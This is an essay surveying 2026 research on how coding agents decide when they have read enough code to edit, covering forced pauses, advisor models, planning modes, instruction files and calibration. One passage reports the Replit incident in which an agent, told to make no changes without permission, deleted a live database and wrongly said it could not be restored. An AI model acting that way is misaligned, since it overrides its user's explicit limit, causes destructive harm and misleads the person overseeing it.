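A model that often guesses correctly from half the evidence would learn to stop looking early. This could encourage a coding agent to edit prematurely, though it may be fine for trivia. The risk is greater if the tests that determine the outcome miss some mistakes. Someone would also have to specify the relevant code for all the training tasks, which took *ContextBench*'s experts about 40 minutes per task.

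These systems show that foraging theory can help in designing a search, but not that a language model forages when nobody has built the theory into it. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) looks for foraging inside models. It builds on evidence that people listing things from memory alternate between staying with one cluster of ideas and jumping to another.

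### Remembering what they have read

A developer who fixes a bug in a familiar project may know which modules are fragile and why someone wrote an odd-looking condition. An agent usually starts each task with only its training and any notes the project provides. Files such as `AGENTS.md` are meant to supply such knowledge, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that they didn't significantly change how many tasks agents completed.

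Agents also reread a lot of code within a single task. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* covers 1,200 runs. In 64 to 92% of tasks, depending on the setup, agents reread code they had already seen in full. In Claude Code, half of these repeats happened because a helper agent had read the code and passed on only a summary, so the main agent had to open it again. In mini-SWE-agent, editing through the shell often gave little feedback, and agents reread the code to find the right line or check that the edit had worked.

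*CORVUS* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4, where 26% of 3,207 file reads were of files the model had already read. It gives some of the same reasons and adds that earlier text can get buried in a long context. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) points out that agents have no built-in way to tell whether they have already read a file.

Developers, like agents, often return to code they have just left, and rereading isn't necessarily a mistake for either. A harness that blocked every repeated read to save money could lead the agent to edit too early, because the code may no longer be in its context.

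### Running code to learn

Both developers and agents run programs to find out what they do. The learners in Piorkowski and colleagues' study paid close attention to the running editor, while the fixers relied more on the source code. Coding agents, like the fixers, have to make a change, but they seem to run code readily. Many write short throwaway scripts that print a value or inspect an object, much as a developer might add a temporary print statement.

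Agents use debuggers, which pause a program so the user can step through it line by line, less than developers do. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) planted single-line faults in 150 short programs and asked three agents, running on recent models including GPT-6.1 Sol, to find them. The agents found nearly all the faults by reading the code alone, and a debugger helped with most of the rest. When the debugger was optional, they ran the program far more often than they stepped through it, and still got most of the debugger's benefit. An agent can read all of a program this short, but in a large project, running the code may be the most efficient way to find out which parts matter.

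Agents don't always learn from what they run. On one Django task, Claude Code ran a test the same wrong way eight times and got the same module error each time. A developer would probably have stopped to work out how the project runs its tests. Across the 1,200 runs, agents repeated a test without changing the code in half to five-sixths of tasks, though in some of these repeats they were trying to see output that had been cut off or was hard to read.

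### Hard tasks and first edits

People might be expected to explore more when a task looks hard. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether agents do by running eight models four times on each task in SWE-bench Verified and comparing the number of tokens each task used with how long reviewers thought it would take a developer. The two were only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.32). Of the tasks reviewers expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

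This doesn't show that agents adapt less well than people. The reviewers estimated the times without doing the tasks, and developers' actual times would also differ from the estimates. A task can be hard for a person and easy for a model that remembers the project, or the other way around.

When Bai and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task, the runs that used the most tokens contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Resolve rates rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next, then leveled off. Some models also used far more tokens on tasks that all eight models failed than on tasks that all eight solved. The difference was about 2 million tokens for Kimi K2 but under 500,000 for GPT-5, possibly because Kimi K2 was worse at detecting that it was stuck.

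Developers seem to start editing once they believe they know enough, though neither they nor agents leave a clear record of why they start. Agents' behavior varies by model. *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several projects, reports, based on a manual reading of runs, that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tend to find the relevant code and start editing early, often with large changes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash explore for longer, then alternate between small edits and tests.

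### Different habits or different circumstances?

Agents vary so much that generalizing about how they explore can be misleading. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyzes 143,209 runs and finds that setups with nearly the same results can work in consistently different ways, depending on the model, the harness and the effort setting. A harness can also produce behavior that looks like an agent's habit. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) notes that short runs may reflect an efficient search or just a low step limit.

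Giving agents some of a developer's knowledge can help show whether they explore differently out of habit or because they know less about the code. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) told agents where a bug was likely to be in 16,248 runs. The agents reached the relevant code sooner, and accurate locations cut the tokens they used by up to 39.2%. But the six automatic methods that supplied the locations did not consistently help them fix more bugs. Agents therefore seem to do much of their searching because they lack a developer's knowledge of where things are. Their wrong fixes need another explanation, though a location is only a small part of what an experienced developer knows.

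Most of the laboratory studies observed developers who didn't know the project, and these developers behaved more like agents than the usual picture of an expert suggests. They read only part of the code, relied on names that sometimes misled them, and missed interactions between distant parts of the program. When agents make the same errors, the cause is probably more their unfamiliarity with the code than anything peculiar to language models.

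Some differences are harder to explain by the agents' lack of project knowledge. The agent that ran a test eight times could see the error each time, and MLEvolve often changed direction without benefiting. Knowing the project better might have helped in both cases, but the agents also seem to have made poor use of what they had already seen.

### Whose changes are better?

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) compared agents' finished code patches with developers'. They took 7,660 successful runs of 18 models in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. Of these, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and the rest were on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five languages. They split each agent's and developer's patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted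 the block as unneeded.

On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation. Outside test files, it changed 1.09 times as many. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's code patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for developers. On DeepSWE, the averages were 79.7% and 78.5%.

Agents' small lead on SWE-bench Verified depends on the check. Developers write some code for cases that the tests don't cover, and a check based only on tests counts it as unneeded. Goel and colleagues also tried a stricter check, which counts a block as needed if it changes the program's behavior in the same way as the developers' patch. Agents trailed by 4.5 percentage points on that check, but this check favors developers, since it uses their patch as the standard. Agents and developers are probably close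 on this measure, and neither check establishes which is ahead.

The researchers also traced each unneeded block of code to the step in which the agent wrote it. Only 154 of the 3,987 blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging, so successful agents nearly always clean up their experiments. Agents wrote most of the unneeded blocks while writing the fix itself, and 89% of the blocks the researchers checked changed how the program behaves.

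An agent can get a high score without having read enough. The study leaves out failed runs, and it checks for unnecessary code, not missing code. Django's one-line `floatformat` fix would get a perfect score despite the crashes it caused, because the tests fail without it. Majgaonkar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents wrote smaller, more local patches than people did but took less account of the surrounding code, especially on harder problems. That study used older models, but its finding is compatible with the newer study's, since an agent can overlook a caller even when its change contains nothing unnecessary.

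### When the agent does the exploring

Developers now often leave part of the exploration to an agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 Cursor and GitHub Copilot sessions in which developers handed over some of the work of understanding code and checking changes. The person who approves an edit may therefore not have read the relevant code, even if the agent has.

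Qiao and colleagues measured how using Copilot affects students' understanding. With Copilot, the students finished the first part of a task in about half the time (632 seconds instead of 1,282) and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests instead of 4.2. On a comprehension test, they scored 7.3 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. They used Copilot second, so practice should have raised their score with it. With only 15 students, though, the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss in comprehension.

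The students who understood the code least spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for the others. That could have left them less time to study the code, or they may have turned to Copilot because they were already lost. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024), in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, suggest that asking a chatbot could also limit what people learn because it gives them one answer and little sense of what else is available, while a web search shows them several places to look. This is a hypothesis, and their example is someone learning about mutual funds, but a developer who sees only a finished edit is in a similar position. One of the students passed all 13 tests by pasting Copilot's first solution, then scored 5 out of 15 on the comprehension test.

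## Does making agents plan or read more before editing help?

Agents that edit later tend to resolve more tasks, but they also tend to run on better models. To find out whether waiting itself helps, researchers have to change what an agent does before its first edit while keeping the model the same. Several groups did this in 2026, using forced pauses, plans, instructions and training.

PAUSE is the most direct test. It works in three steps:

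1. The harness checks every action the agent requests. When the agent first asks the file editor to change one of the project's source files, the harness blocks the request.
2. A second model, the planner, reads the task and the record of what the agent has read and run so far. It doesn't see the blocked edit, and it can't open files or run code. It writes one repair plan, covering the likely cause of the bug, the code to change, and the reasons for the change.
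3. The harness adds the plan to the agent's conversation as a user message. The agent continues with its context intact and can follow the plan or ignore it. The harness doesn't interrupt it again.

The main trials in *PAUSE* used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, as the agent and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner.

| Harness | Benchmark | Agent alone | With PAUSE | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
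|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Verified | 45.4% | 62.2% | 16.8 | 37% |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 50.2% | 65.0% | 14.8 | 29% |
| Pi | Verified | 37.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Multilingual | 28.3% | 43.0% | 14.7 | 52% |

The paper's abstract gives these gains as percentages, but they are percentage points. The plans cost about 4 to 8 cents per task. Pi may have gained least because the shell edits described earlier don't trigger the pause.

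The researchers ran the same tasks with and without PAUSE, so PAUSE caused the average gains. With PAUSE, the agent in OpenHands solved 106 tasks that it had failed alone and failed 22 that it had solved alone, a difference too large to be chance. But the two conditions were separate runs, so, as Thupakula points out, comparing them can't show what a plan would have done at a given moment in a particular run.

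### The pause, the plan or the better model?

PAUSE makes the agent stop, gives it a plan, and brings in a stronger model. To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers took failed OpenHands runs, restored each one to the last recorded reasoning step before the agent's first edit, and let it continue under different conditions.

| What the agent received | Qwen3-Coder-30B: tasks recovered (of 223) | Devstral-small: tasks recovered (of 174) |
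|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 14 |
| A message asking it to reconsider | 13 | 17 |
| A plan from its own model | 12 | 20 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 | 12 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 29 |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 | 53 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the stronger model's plans. Qwen3-Coder-30B recovered only three more tasks when it wrote its own plan than when it simply continued. With GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, it recovered 70 more.

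The plans also worked without the pause. Fresh agents given GPT-5.6 Sol's plans at the start of each task recovered 81 tasks instead of 79, though they used 22% more tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol may have written some of the plans from memory, since the tasks and their fixes are public. The researchers also didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, so the trials don't show whether having it advise a weaker model works better than having it do the tasks itself.

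Bad plans can make agents do worse. With plans from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, another small model, the resolve rate over all 500 tasks fell from 45.6% to 43.4%. When 178 runs that had originally succeeded were replayed, 26 failed with Qwen's plans, compared with 10 with GPT-5.6 Sol's plans and 10 with no plan.

The recovery test puts self-planning at a disadvantage because it includes only tasks the agent has already failed, and a model that plans from the same evidence may well repeat its mistake. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested plans at the start of fresh runs. Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, and only the source of the plan varied.

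| Who wrote the plan | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0%, depending on settings |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

Here self-planning gained 5.4 points (27 tasks), which is probably more than noise. It gained only 1.4 points (seven tasks) in OpenCode and 1.8 points (nine tasks) in mini-SWE-agent, and both gains could easily be chance.

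The planner had up to 500 turns to explore the code without editing it, on top of the 100 turns that every agent had for the fix. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gains entirely to the quality of the plans, but the gain from self-planning could come from the extra reading, and Claude's plans may have been better partly because Claude explored better.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested whether the content of a plan matters by giving agents either a real plan or a sham one, on retail tasks rather than coding tasks. Agents succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often with the real plan. The 90% interval runs from 1.2 to 13.4 points, so the effect could be small.

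### Does it matter when the advice arrives?

If a premature edit does lasting damage, advice should work much better before the first edit than after it. PAUSE tested this on 161 failed runs that could be restored at four points. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new plan at each point, and the agent always had the same number of steps left.

| When the plan arrived | Tasks recovered (of 161) |
|---|---|
| After 20% of the run | 43 |
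| At the last reasoning step before the first edit | 56 |
| Immediately before the first edit | 50 |
| After 90% of the run | 50 |

None of the other points differed significantly from the usual one, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate advantage for any of the four. The early plans did worst, perhaps because the planner had less of the agent's investigation to work from. The late plans recovered nearly as many tasks even though they arrived after the agent had edited the code, so an agent with good advice can apparently undo a bad edit on tasks like these.

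*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, LivePlan, which can step in before an agent tries to edit. It uses fixed rules to look for ten warning signs. One is "premature patching", or editing before locating the relevant code. When this happens, LivePlan blocks the edit and gives the agent advice about its next step, usually from a stronger model. If the agent instead searches and reads for seven steps in a row, LivePlan suggests that it focus its search, reproduce the bug, or start editing if it knows enough.

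The table shows resolve rates on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

| Intervention | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| Standard messages at warning signs | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Stronger model's advice every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| Stronger model's advice at warning signs (LivePlan) | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

The standard messages, a simple nudge, helped little. To reduce the effect of chance, Liu and colleagues looked separately at tasks on which the unaided agent got the same result twice. On those tasks, the messages gained 0.5, 3.8 and 0 points. LivePlan's gains shrank to between 3.4 and 9.9 points, no doubt partly because this check removes the borderline tasks, where advice can most easily change the result. The researchers did not test an advisor of the same strength as the agent, because they assumed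 it would have nothing to add.

On SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan detected a skipped stage of the work, such as finding the code or testing the fix, in 80.7% of DeepSeek-V3's runs but only 1.9% of runs by MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three agents. It warned MiniMax-M2.5 about prolonged searching in 48.7% of its runs.

Those warnings can themselves cause an agent to edit too early. On one task from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, LivePlan interrupted MiniMax-M2.5 at step 14 and told it to start editing. The advice correctly identified all five parts of the fix, but the agent made only some of the changes, later decided that one of them was wrong, and submitted an incomplete patch. Without LivePlan, the same model kept reading until step 24 and then solved the task.

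Advice to keep reading can also backfire. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had just opened the exact location of a bug when an advisor, which checked in every five steps, wrongly told it to keep exploring. By the time the advisor suggested a fix, the agent had decided to give up.

SICA, an agent from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), has an "overseer" model that reviews the run every 30 seconds by default, or when something important happens. *PAUSE* compares all three systems using SWE-agent, with Qwen3-Coder-30B as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the advisor.

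| System | Verified | Cost of advice | Multilingual | Cost of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50.2% | – | 28.3% | – |
| LivePlan | 61.8% | $26 | 39.3% | $16 |
| PAUSE | 65.0% | $26 | 43.0% | $24 |
| SICA's overseer | 67.6% | $232 | 44.3% | $160 |

PAUSE didn't differ significantly from either other system on either benchmark. Three different rules for when to step in all produced large gains with the same advisor, another sign that the advice matters more than its timing. PAUSE's main advantages are that it costs far less than SICA's overseer and has a simpler trigger than LivePlan, whose rules need manual adjustment for each new agent, as *Cadence* (2026) notes.

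### Telling agents to explore first

Most harnesses already tell agents to explore before they edit. SWE-agent's standard instructions are to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it, and check the fix. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) varied only these instructions across 21,120 runs of four models, so its comparisons are causal.

All four models resolved fewer tasks when the researchers removed the instructions. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small because they still worked in much the same order. It was much larger for DeepSeek-R1. Repeating the instructions every five steps improved results, perhaps because agents lose track of them as a run gets longer.

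More detailed instructions weren't always better. When the researchers asked agents to run the project's existing tests before exploring the code and again at the end, DeepSeek-V3 became less successful, probably because the long test output distracted it. The standard instructions could also mislead the models. Each model solved some tasks, between 11 and 34, only when it had no instructions. Some of this was chance, but in other cases the model had followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, written a faulty test, and then kept changing its fix to satisfy that test.

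In one variation, the researchers told agents to edit sooner, by writing the fix before reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 resolved 196 tasks instead of 191, but the gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did moderately worse, even though Devstral-small usually still reproduced the bug first.

Newer models seem to gain little from being told to plan. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tested three OpenAI models in Codex on programs that agents extend over several rounds. Some prompts told the model to plan before coding, and others simply asked for a solution. On one of the benchmark's solve rates, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 4.6 points lower when told to plan and GPT-5.5 scored 4.1 points lower, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.5 points higher. On another solve rate, all three scored between 0.5 and 1.5 points higher when told to plan.

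Mehtiyev and Assunção found a similar pattern when they compared system prompts. OpenHands' prompt has 5,602 characters, while SWE-agent's has about 350. Claude 4 Sonnet made only the small gain mentioned earlier when it moved from SWE-agent to OpenHands, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 19.4 points. They conclude that strong models need less guidance. That is plausible, but the two harnesses also have different tools, so we can't tell from these separate runs how much of either gain came from the prompt.

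### Rules and planning modes

A harness can also enforce reading. The prompt in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tells the model that the harness will reject any edit to a file it hasn't read, and that it must read a file in full before overwriting it. No published trial seems to compare agents with and without such a rule. The rule should prevent edits to unread files, but it can't make an agent open the other files that an edit depends on.

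The evidence is stronger for giving agents a better way to read code. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gives agents a tool that reads code by its structure instead of as plain text. Removing the tool lowered the resolve rate by 7.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini. Without it, the agents repeatedly read whole files, and Qwen3-32B took in 41% more text.

Claude Code and OpenCode also have planning modes, in which the agent explores the project and writes a plan before it changes any code. *DCAS* comes closest to a controlled test of this approach. Planning modes can be awkward to build. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a read-only mode that the agent sometimes failed to leave, so a person had to step in. The developers replaced it with a helper agent that writes the plan, and the user then approves the plan or asks for changes.

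An agent may not carry out a plan even after the user approves it. In a user study in *Waypoint* (2026), one participant accepted a plan to restructure the code to avoid changing 83 call sites one by one. The agent added the new module but connected only one call site to it.

### Project instruction files

Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents on the same tasks with and without `AGENTS.md` or similar files. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written such files.

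The files led agents to explore and test more but not to resolve significantly more tasks. Model-written files lowered the resolve rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. This is the clearest causal evidence that an agent can explore more without resolving more tasks, although the extra exploration may have missed the code that mattered.

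The instruction files didn't help agents find the right code any faster either. Agents took about as many steps to reach a file that the reference patch changes with the instruction files as without them, except GPT-5.1 mini, which took significantly more. It often searched for and read the instruction file, sometimes several times, even though the harness had already put the text in its context.

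Prakhar Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* suggests an explanation. It examined runs that had narrowly failed and found that the agents usually had the facts they needed. On one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but instead wrote code that tried again after a failure. Nothing in the project's instruction file would have corrected that choice.

The files seem more useful for facts that an agent would otherwise learn only by trial and error. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the whole file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri found this effect only after looking through the data, and it involved just five tasks.

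Even the content of the rules may matter less than people expect. *Cortex* (2026) cites an experiment in which randomly chosen rule files from other developers helped Claude Code as much as carefully selected ones. It also describes a coding task in which Claude Code never opened its store of relevant notes. The notes reached the agent in every run when the harness inserted them automatically, for example when the agent touched a matching file.

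### Training agents to explore

Training could teach models to explore code well without being prompted. Thangarajah and colleagues ran GLM-4.7, an open model, in Claude Code and had it plan and then fix real bugs. They kept 576 successful runs and trained the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B to imitate them. They trained one version only on the planning phases, in which GLM-4.7 explored the code and wrote a plan but changed nothing.

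| Training | Resolve rate without a planning phase | Resolve rate with its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Planning phases only | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| Planning and fixing | 52.8% | 55.8% |

The model trained only on planning improved by 11 points even when it worked without a plan. It may have learned to investigate better, but it may also have learned how to use Claude Code's tools. Without a planning phase, the version trained on both phases gained 10 points in Claude Code but only 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, which suggests that learning the tools explains part of the gain. A fairer test would also train a model on successful runs that had no planning phase.

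This method teaches by imitation and doesn't directly reward reading enough. Qian and Liu's InForage rewards models for finding the necessary documents, but it trains them to answer questions from the web rather than to edit code. LivePlan proposes, as future work, rewarding agents at each step for following good advice. Rewarding agents for reading enough would require checking what they read before they edited. Thangarajah and colleagues' resolve rates can't provide that check, because a model can resolve more tasks without reading more.

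## How should an agent decide that it knows enough to edit safely?

Prompts, plans and harness rules can delay an agent's first edit, but the agent still has to judge whether another file is worth opening. One way to judge this comes from decision theory, which defines the value of information as the loss that someone can expect to avoid by learning something before they act. An agent should keep reading as long as that value outweighs the effort of reading.

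### Is it worth reading the callers?

Suppose an agent is about to change what a function returns. It estimates a 20% chance that a caller it hasn't seen depends on the old behavior. Reading the callers takes 1 unit of effort and reveals such a dependency, if one exists, 90% of the time. If the agent finds one, it adjusts the edit and avoids breaking the caller.

Reading therefore prevents a mistake with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If a wrong edit costs L units, reading pays when

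0.18 × L > 1

so L has to be more than about 5.6.

| What happens to a wrong edit | Cost of the mistake | Expected loss avoided by reading | Worth 1 unit of reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests catch it and the agent repairs it | 3 | 0.54 | No |
| It reaches users | 50 | 9 | Yes |

The agent usually can't be sure whether tests would catch the mistake. With these numbers, it should skip reading the callers only if it expects the tests to catch at least 95% of such mistakes. At 90%, the average loss from a mistake would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 7.7 units, and reading the callers would be worthwhile.

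The calculation also gives a stopping point, which the marginal value theorem does not. If the agent reads the callers and finds no dependency, the chance that one exists falls from 20% to about 2.4%. If a mistake would mean a loss of 50 units, a second check as good as the first would reduce the expected loss by 1.1 units, which makes it barely worth doing, and a third would reduce it by only about 0.1.

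An agent can only weigh dangers it has thought of, however, which rules out surprises like Django's crash on 0.0000.

### The case for editing early

The strongest reason to edit early is that the agent can learn from testing the edit. In the example, if tests are certain to catch the mistake, editing first takes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units on average, while reading first takes 1 unit and still leaves a 2% chance of the mistake.

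A test can also reveal problems the agent wouldn't have looked for. An agent chooses which files to read based on what it already suspects, but a project's test suite checks behavior that other developers cared about. A failing test can lead the agent to a caller it didn't know existed.

Agents can recover from a wrong first edit. In Cim and colleagues' data, the model Seed-OSS needed an average of 3.6 versions to reach a correct patch on SWE-bench Pro. That average excludes runs that never produced a correct patch, so it doesn't show how likely recovery is.

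Early code doesn't have to harm later work either. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code written for the earlier ones. When hidden tests had confirmed the earlier code, every model did almost as well building on its own work as on the human developers' work, with a difference of at most 4 percentage points.

Fowler argues in *The Spec Can Come Later* (2026) that programming is one of the main ways developers discover their requirements, and says that his own first specifications are always wrong. When developers are still discovering their requirements this way, an agent that investigates at length before its first edit may answer the wrong questions.

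### Mistakes that tests miss

The argument for early edits fails when tests are too weak to catch mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by telling agents nothing about the hidden tests. Ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of the 20-request chains. Much of that drop comes from the risk of failure adding up over a chain. With a 5% chance of failure per request, only about 36% of chains would get through all 20 without a failure.

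Agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, though those tests barely lowered the chance of an error. More importantly, they later fixed only 14 to 33% of the hidden test failures. They also failed the same request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from broken code than when they started from the developers' code.

Reviewing the code didn't solve the problem, since agents were right only 53% of the time about whether an implementation worked. Outside feedback helped more. Telling agents only that verification had failed, then giving them one chance to repair the code, raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. Agents can learn from an early edit if they find out that it was wrong.

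Some mistakes also get past the people who review agents' work. Barnett (2026, *Who Finishes the Job?*) followed 6,774 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by coding agents and accepted by maintainers. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of change, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing context.

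### Commands that the agent can't undo

Restoring a source file doesn't undo an e-mail, a payment or a change to a live database. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission. He reported that the agent then erased the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

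More reading might not have prevented this, because Lemkin had already told the agent not to act. But the incident shows how badly an agent can misjudge whether a step is reversible. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which limits the damage an agent can do when it misjudges.

An agent should therefore require more certainty before taking actions that are harder to undo. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends that an agent consult the user at a much lower level of uncertainty before deleting a file than before running a search. OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, includes a prompt that tells the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check with the user before irreversible or destructive actions.

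### Do agents know when they are unsure?

To calculate the value of reading, an agent needs a rough idea of how likely it is to be wrong. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such estimates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each patch, another agent running the same model read the project and estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

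| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An agent this overconfident would stop reading too soon. If the agent in the worked example put the chance of a hidden dependency at 2% instead of 20%, it would expect reading the callers to avoid a loss of only 0.9 units, even when a mistake would lose 50. It would therefore skip them, although reading them would avoid a loss of 9 units on average.

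A harness could correct the average estimate by comparing past estimates with results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling the estimates this way almost eliminated the gap between predicted and actual success. But the estimates still barely separated good patches from bad ones. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rescaling could make an agent more cautious overall without helping it identify which edits need more reading.

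The models made the estimates closest to the decision to edit when they could read the project but not run code, and no patch had been written. These scored slightly higher, at 0.53 to 0.64, though the differences could be due to chance. On one task, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but that patch failed.

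Doubts that arose during a run were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident during 97% of its runs, but its confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Requiring it to keep reading whenever it felt less sure would often have wasted effort.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate worked better. On one task, the patch added a field to a list of data to fetch. In an ordinary review, the agent found the patch plausible and gave it an 85% chance of success. In a bug-hunting review, the agent discovered that another function would leave the field out of the output and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost an average of $0.52 instead of $0.23, and for GPT-5.2-Codex they lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally.

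These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may be better calibrated. But Cuadron and Gupta's 53% figure is from late 2026 and includes GPT-6 Astra, which suggests agents still struggle to judge finished code.

### Can agents follow the rule if someone gives them the odds?

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) separates estimating the odds from using them. In its simplest task, one of several boxes contains a prize, and the model is given the probability that each box holds it. The model can open a box and finish, or check one first, which reduces the prize by a fixed share.

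Suppose there are two boxes and the first has an 80% chance of holding the prize. Opening it immediately wins 0.8 of the prize on average. If checking which box is right shrinks the prize by 10%, the model is certain to win 0.9, so it should check. If checking shrinks it by 30%, the model would win only 0.7, so it should open the first box immediately. Even a small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the best strategy when it had the odds.

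In a second task, closer to programming, the model had to load a data file without knowing its column separator, quote character or header layout. The file name gave some clues. The model could test one feature of the format at a time, or run its code on a guess and learn from any error. Both approaches had drawbacks, so running the code on a guess, the equivalent of an early edit, was sometimes the better choice.

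Models didn't learn to make this tradeoff well from prompting or ordinary reinforcement learning. They did better when given the probabilities of the likely formats, which a small separate model estimated from the file name. This suggests that models have more trouble estimating the probabilities than reasoning about them. Estimating them is much harder in a codebase, because nobody can list every way an edit might go wrong. A harness might still learn useful averages, such as how often changes to a particular module have broken its callers.

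### Rules for when to stop reading

Without reliable probabilities, an agent needs a simpler rule. The table lists five candidates and shows how an overconfident agent could satisfy each one without knowing enough.

| Stop reading when the agent | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|
| Can name the exact change | It names a wrong or incomplete change |
| Finds that most search results point to one area | It searched only for words that fit its first guess |
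| Has answered fixed questions about callers and tests | It answers from assumptions |
| Correctly predicts a test result | It picks a test that would pass anyway |
| Has used up its reading budget | The budget is too small for the task |

The first two rules come from OpenAI's GPT-5 guide, which offers them to developers who want the model to search less. The guide suggests that the model stop searching when it can name the exact content to change, or when about 70% of the top search results point to the same area. If the results conflict, the guide suggests running one more round of searches and then proceeding.

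Both rules are better at showing that an agent has found the code than that it knows enough to change it. The agent that fixed django-11138 only for MySQL would have satisfied both, because it could name an exact change and its search had led it only to MySQL code. OpenAI also recommends varied searches, which would make agreement between the results more meaningful.

The GPT-5 guide also tells the model to trace only the code it will modify or "whose contracts you rely on". That covers functions that the edited code calls. It doesn't cover callers, which rely on the edited code, so an agent could follow this advice and never look at them. The GPT-6.2 guide partly fills this gap with a prompt that tells the model to preserve behavior that callers rely on before it consolidates or removes code.

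A fixed list of questions can direct the agent to what it hasn't considered. Sillito and colleagues' catalogue of developers' questions is a good starting point, and four would cover many of the failures in these studies:

1. What calls this code, and what do the callers expect?
2. Does the same logic appear anywhere else?
3. Which tests run this code?
4. What happens with empty, zero or extreme values?

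The second question might have caught the mistake in django-11138, and the fourth might have caught the crash in `floatformat`, though good questions are easier to choose after seeing the failures. An overconfident agent could also answer "nothing else calls it" without checking, so the harness could require each answer to cite a search result or a line of code in the trajectory. That would at least show that the agent had looked.

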